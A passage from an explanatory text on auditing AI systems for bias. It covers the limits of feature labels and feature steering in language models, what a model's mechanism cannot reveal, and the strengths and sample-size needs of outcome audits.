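Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. People can make explanation tools report harmless reasons for a biased model's decisions, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes.

Labels chosen in good faith can also mislead. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers adjusted 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They had labelled each feature according to the text that activated it. To strengthen or weaken a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations, with multipliers from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on knowledge tests stayed fairly stable. Beyond that range they fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

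The text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what will happen when engineers change the feature. One feature, which researchers labelled "gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its multiplier from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature did not necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion had a larger effect on answers about immigration (22%) than a feature for immigration itself (4%).

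Strengthening either of two features in the model, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to reduce bias on all nine social dimensions in the main test. The second did so without lowering accuracy on the test, and reduced the age bias score by 17%. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and tested 29 of the model's millions of features. Anthropic also found in a small experiment that changing the prompt worked about as precisely as adjusting features.

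*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that adjusting a feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, worsened its factual recall and reasoning. An engineer who edits a model's internals to reduce one bias therefore needs to test for changes in its other biases and abilities.

### What a mechanism cannot settle

Even a complete and accurate account of how a model works leaves some questions open, including whether its rules are just. Anyone can read the rule that invites applicants from North and rejects those from South, but whether it is unjust depends on how much living nearby matters for the job and why the two groups live where they do.

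A model's mechanism also doesn't show whether the label it is trained to predict is fair. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care was built to predict their costs. Studying its inputs could have confirmed that it did so without revealing that costs understated Black patients' needs.

Examining a model's internals also cannot reveal what happens after it produces its output. A recruiter may ignore a score or follow it only for some candidates. In an advertising auction, rival bids can determine whether women see a job advert even if the platform's predictions treat both sexes equally.

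Outcome audits study the decisions and their results. Some send the system matched files, and others compare what happened to real people:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model's internals | Which information changes an output | Unfair labels and anything that happens after the output | The model's internal numbers |
| Matched files | Whether a sign of group membership changes a decision | Proxies that are the same in both files | A way to submit many test cases |
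| Comparison of real outcomes | How large the gap is among the people affected | The cause of the gap | Records of decisions and people's groups |

A matched-file audit that changes only the applicant's name would find no bias in the firm that selects by district, because both files have the same address. Records of real applicants would show the gap between 80% and 20%, but they would look the same whether the past recruiters were prejudiced or just preferred people who lived nearby.

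Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total, as with the medical appointments for transgender patients, so an auditor needs separate figures for each job or service.

Detecting a small gap takes a lot of data. If about half of all applicants get an interview, an auditor needs roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Auditors need fewer cases if they use matched pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If changing the name alters the decision in 10% of pairs, about 870 pairs are enough to detect the same gap.

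Checking whether a decision was right requires knowing what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid. Lenders know this for the loans they made but not for the ones they refused, so a comparison limited to accepted borrowers can't show how many reliable people the model turned away. It also can't easily show whether the label was fair to those people.

These methods also depend on who has access. Arcuschin and colleagues tested commercial models from outside by sending them files and reading the answers. Outsiders can test a model's internals only if its maker releases the internal numbers. Usually only an employer or its software supplier has records of real applicants, and those records often omit race. An outside auditor may therefore be able to show that a model reacts to names without learning how many people it has affected.
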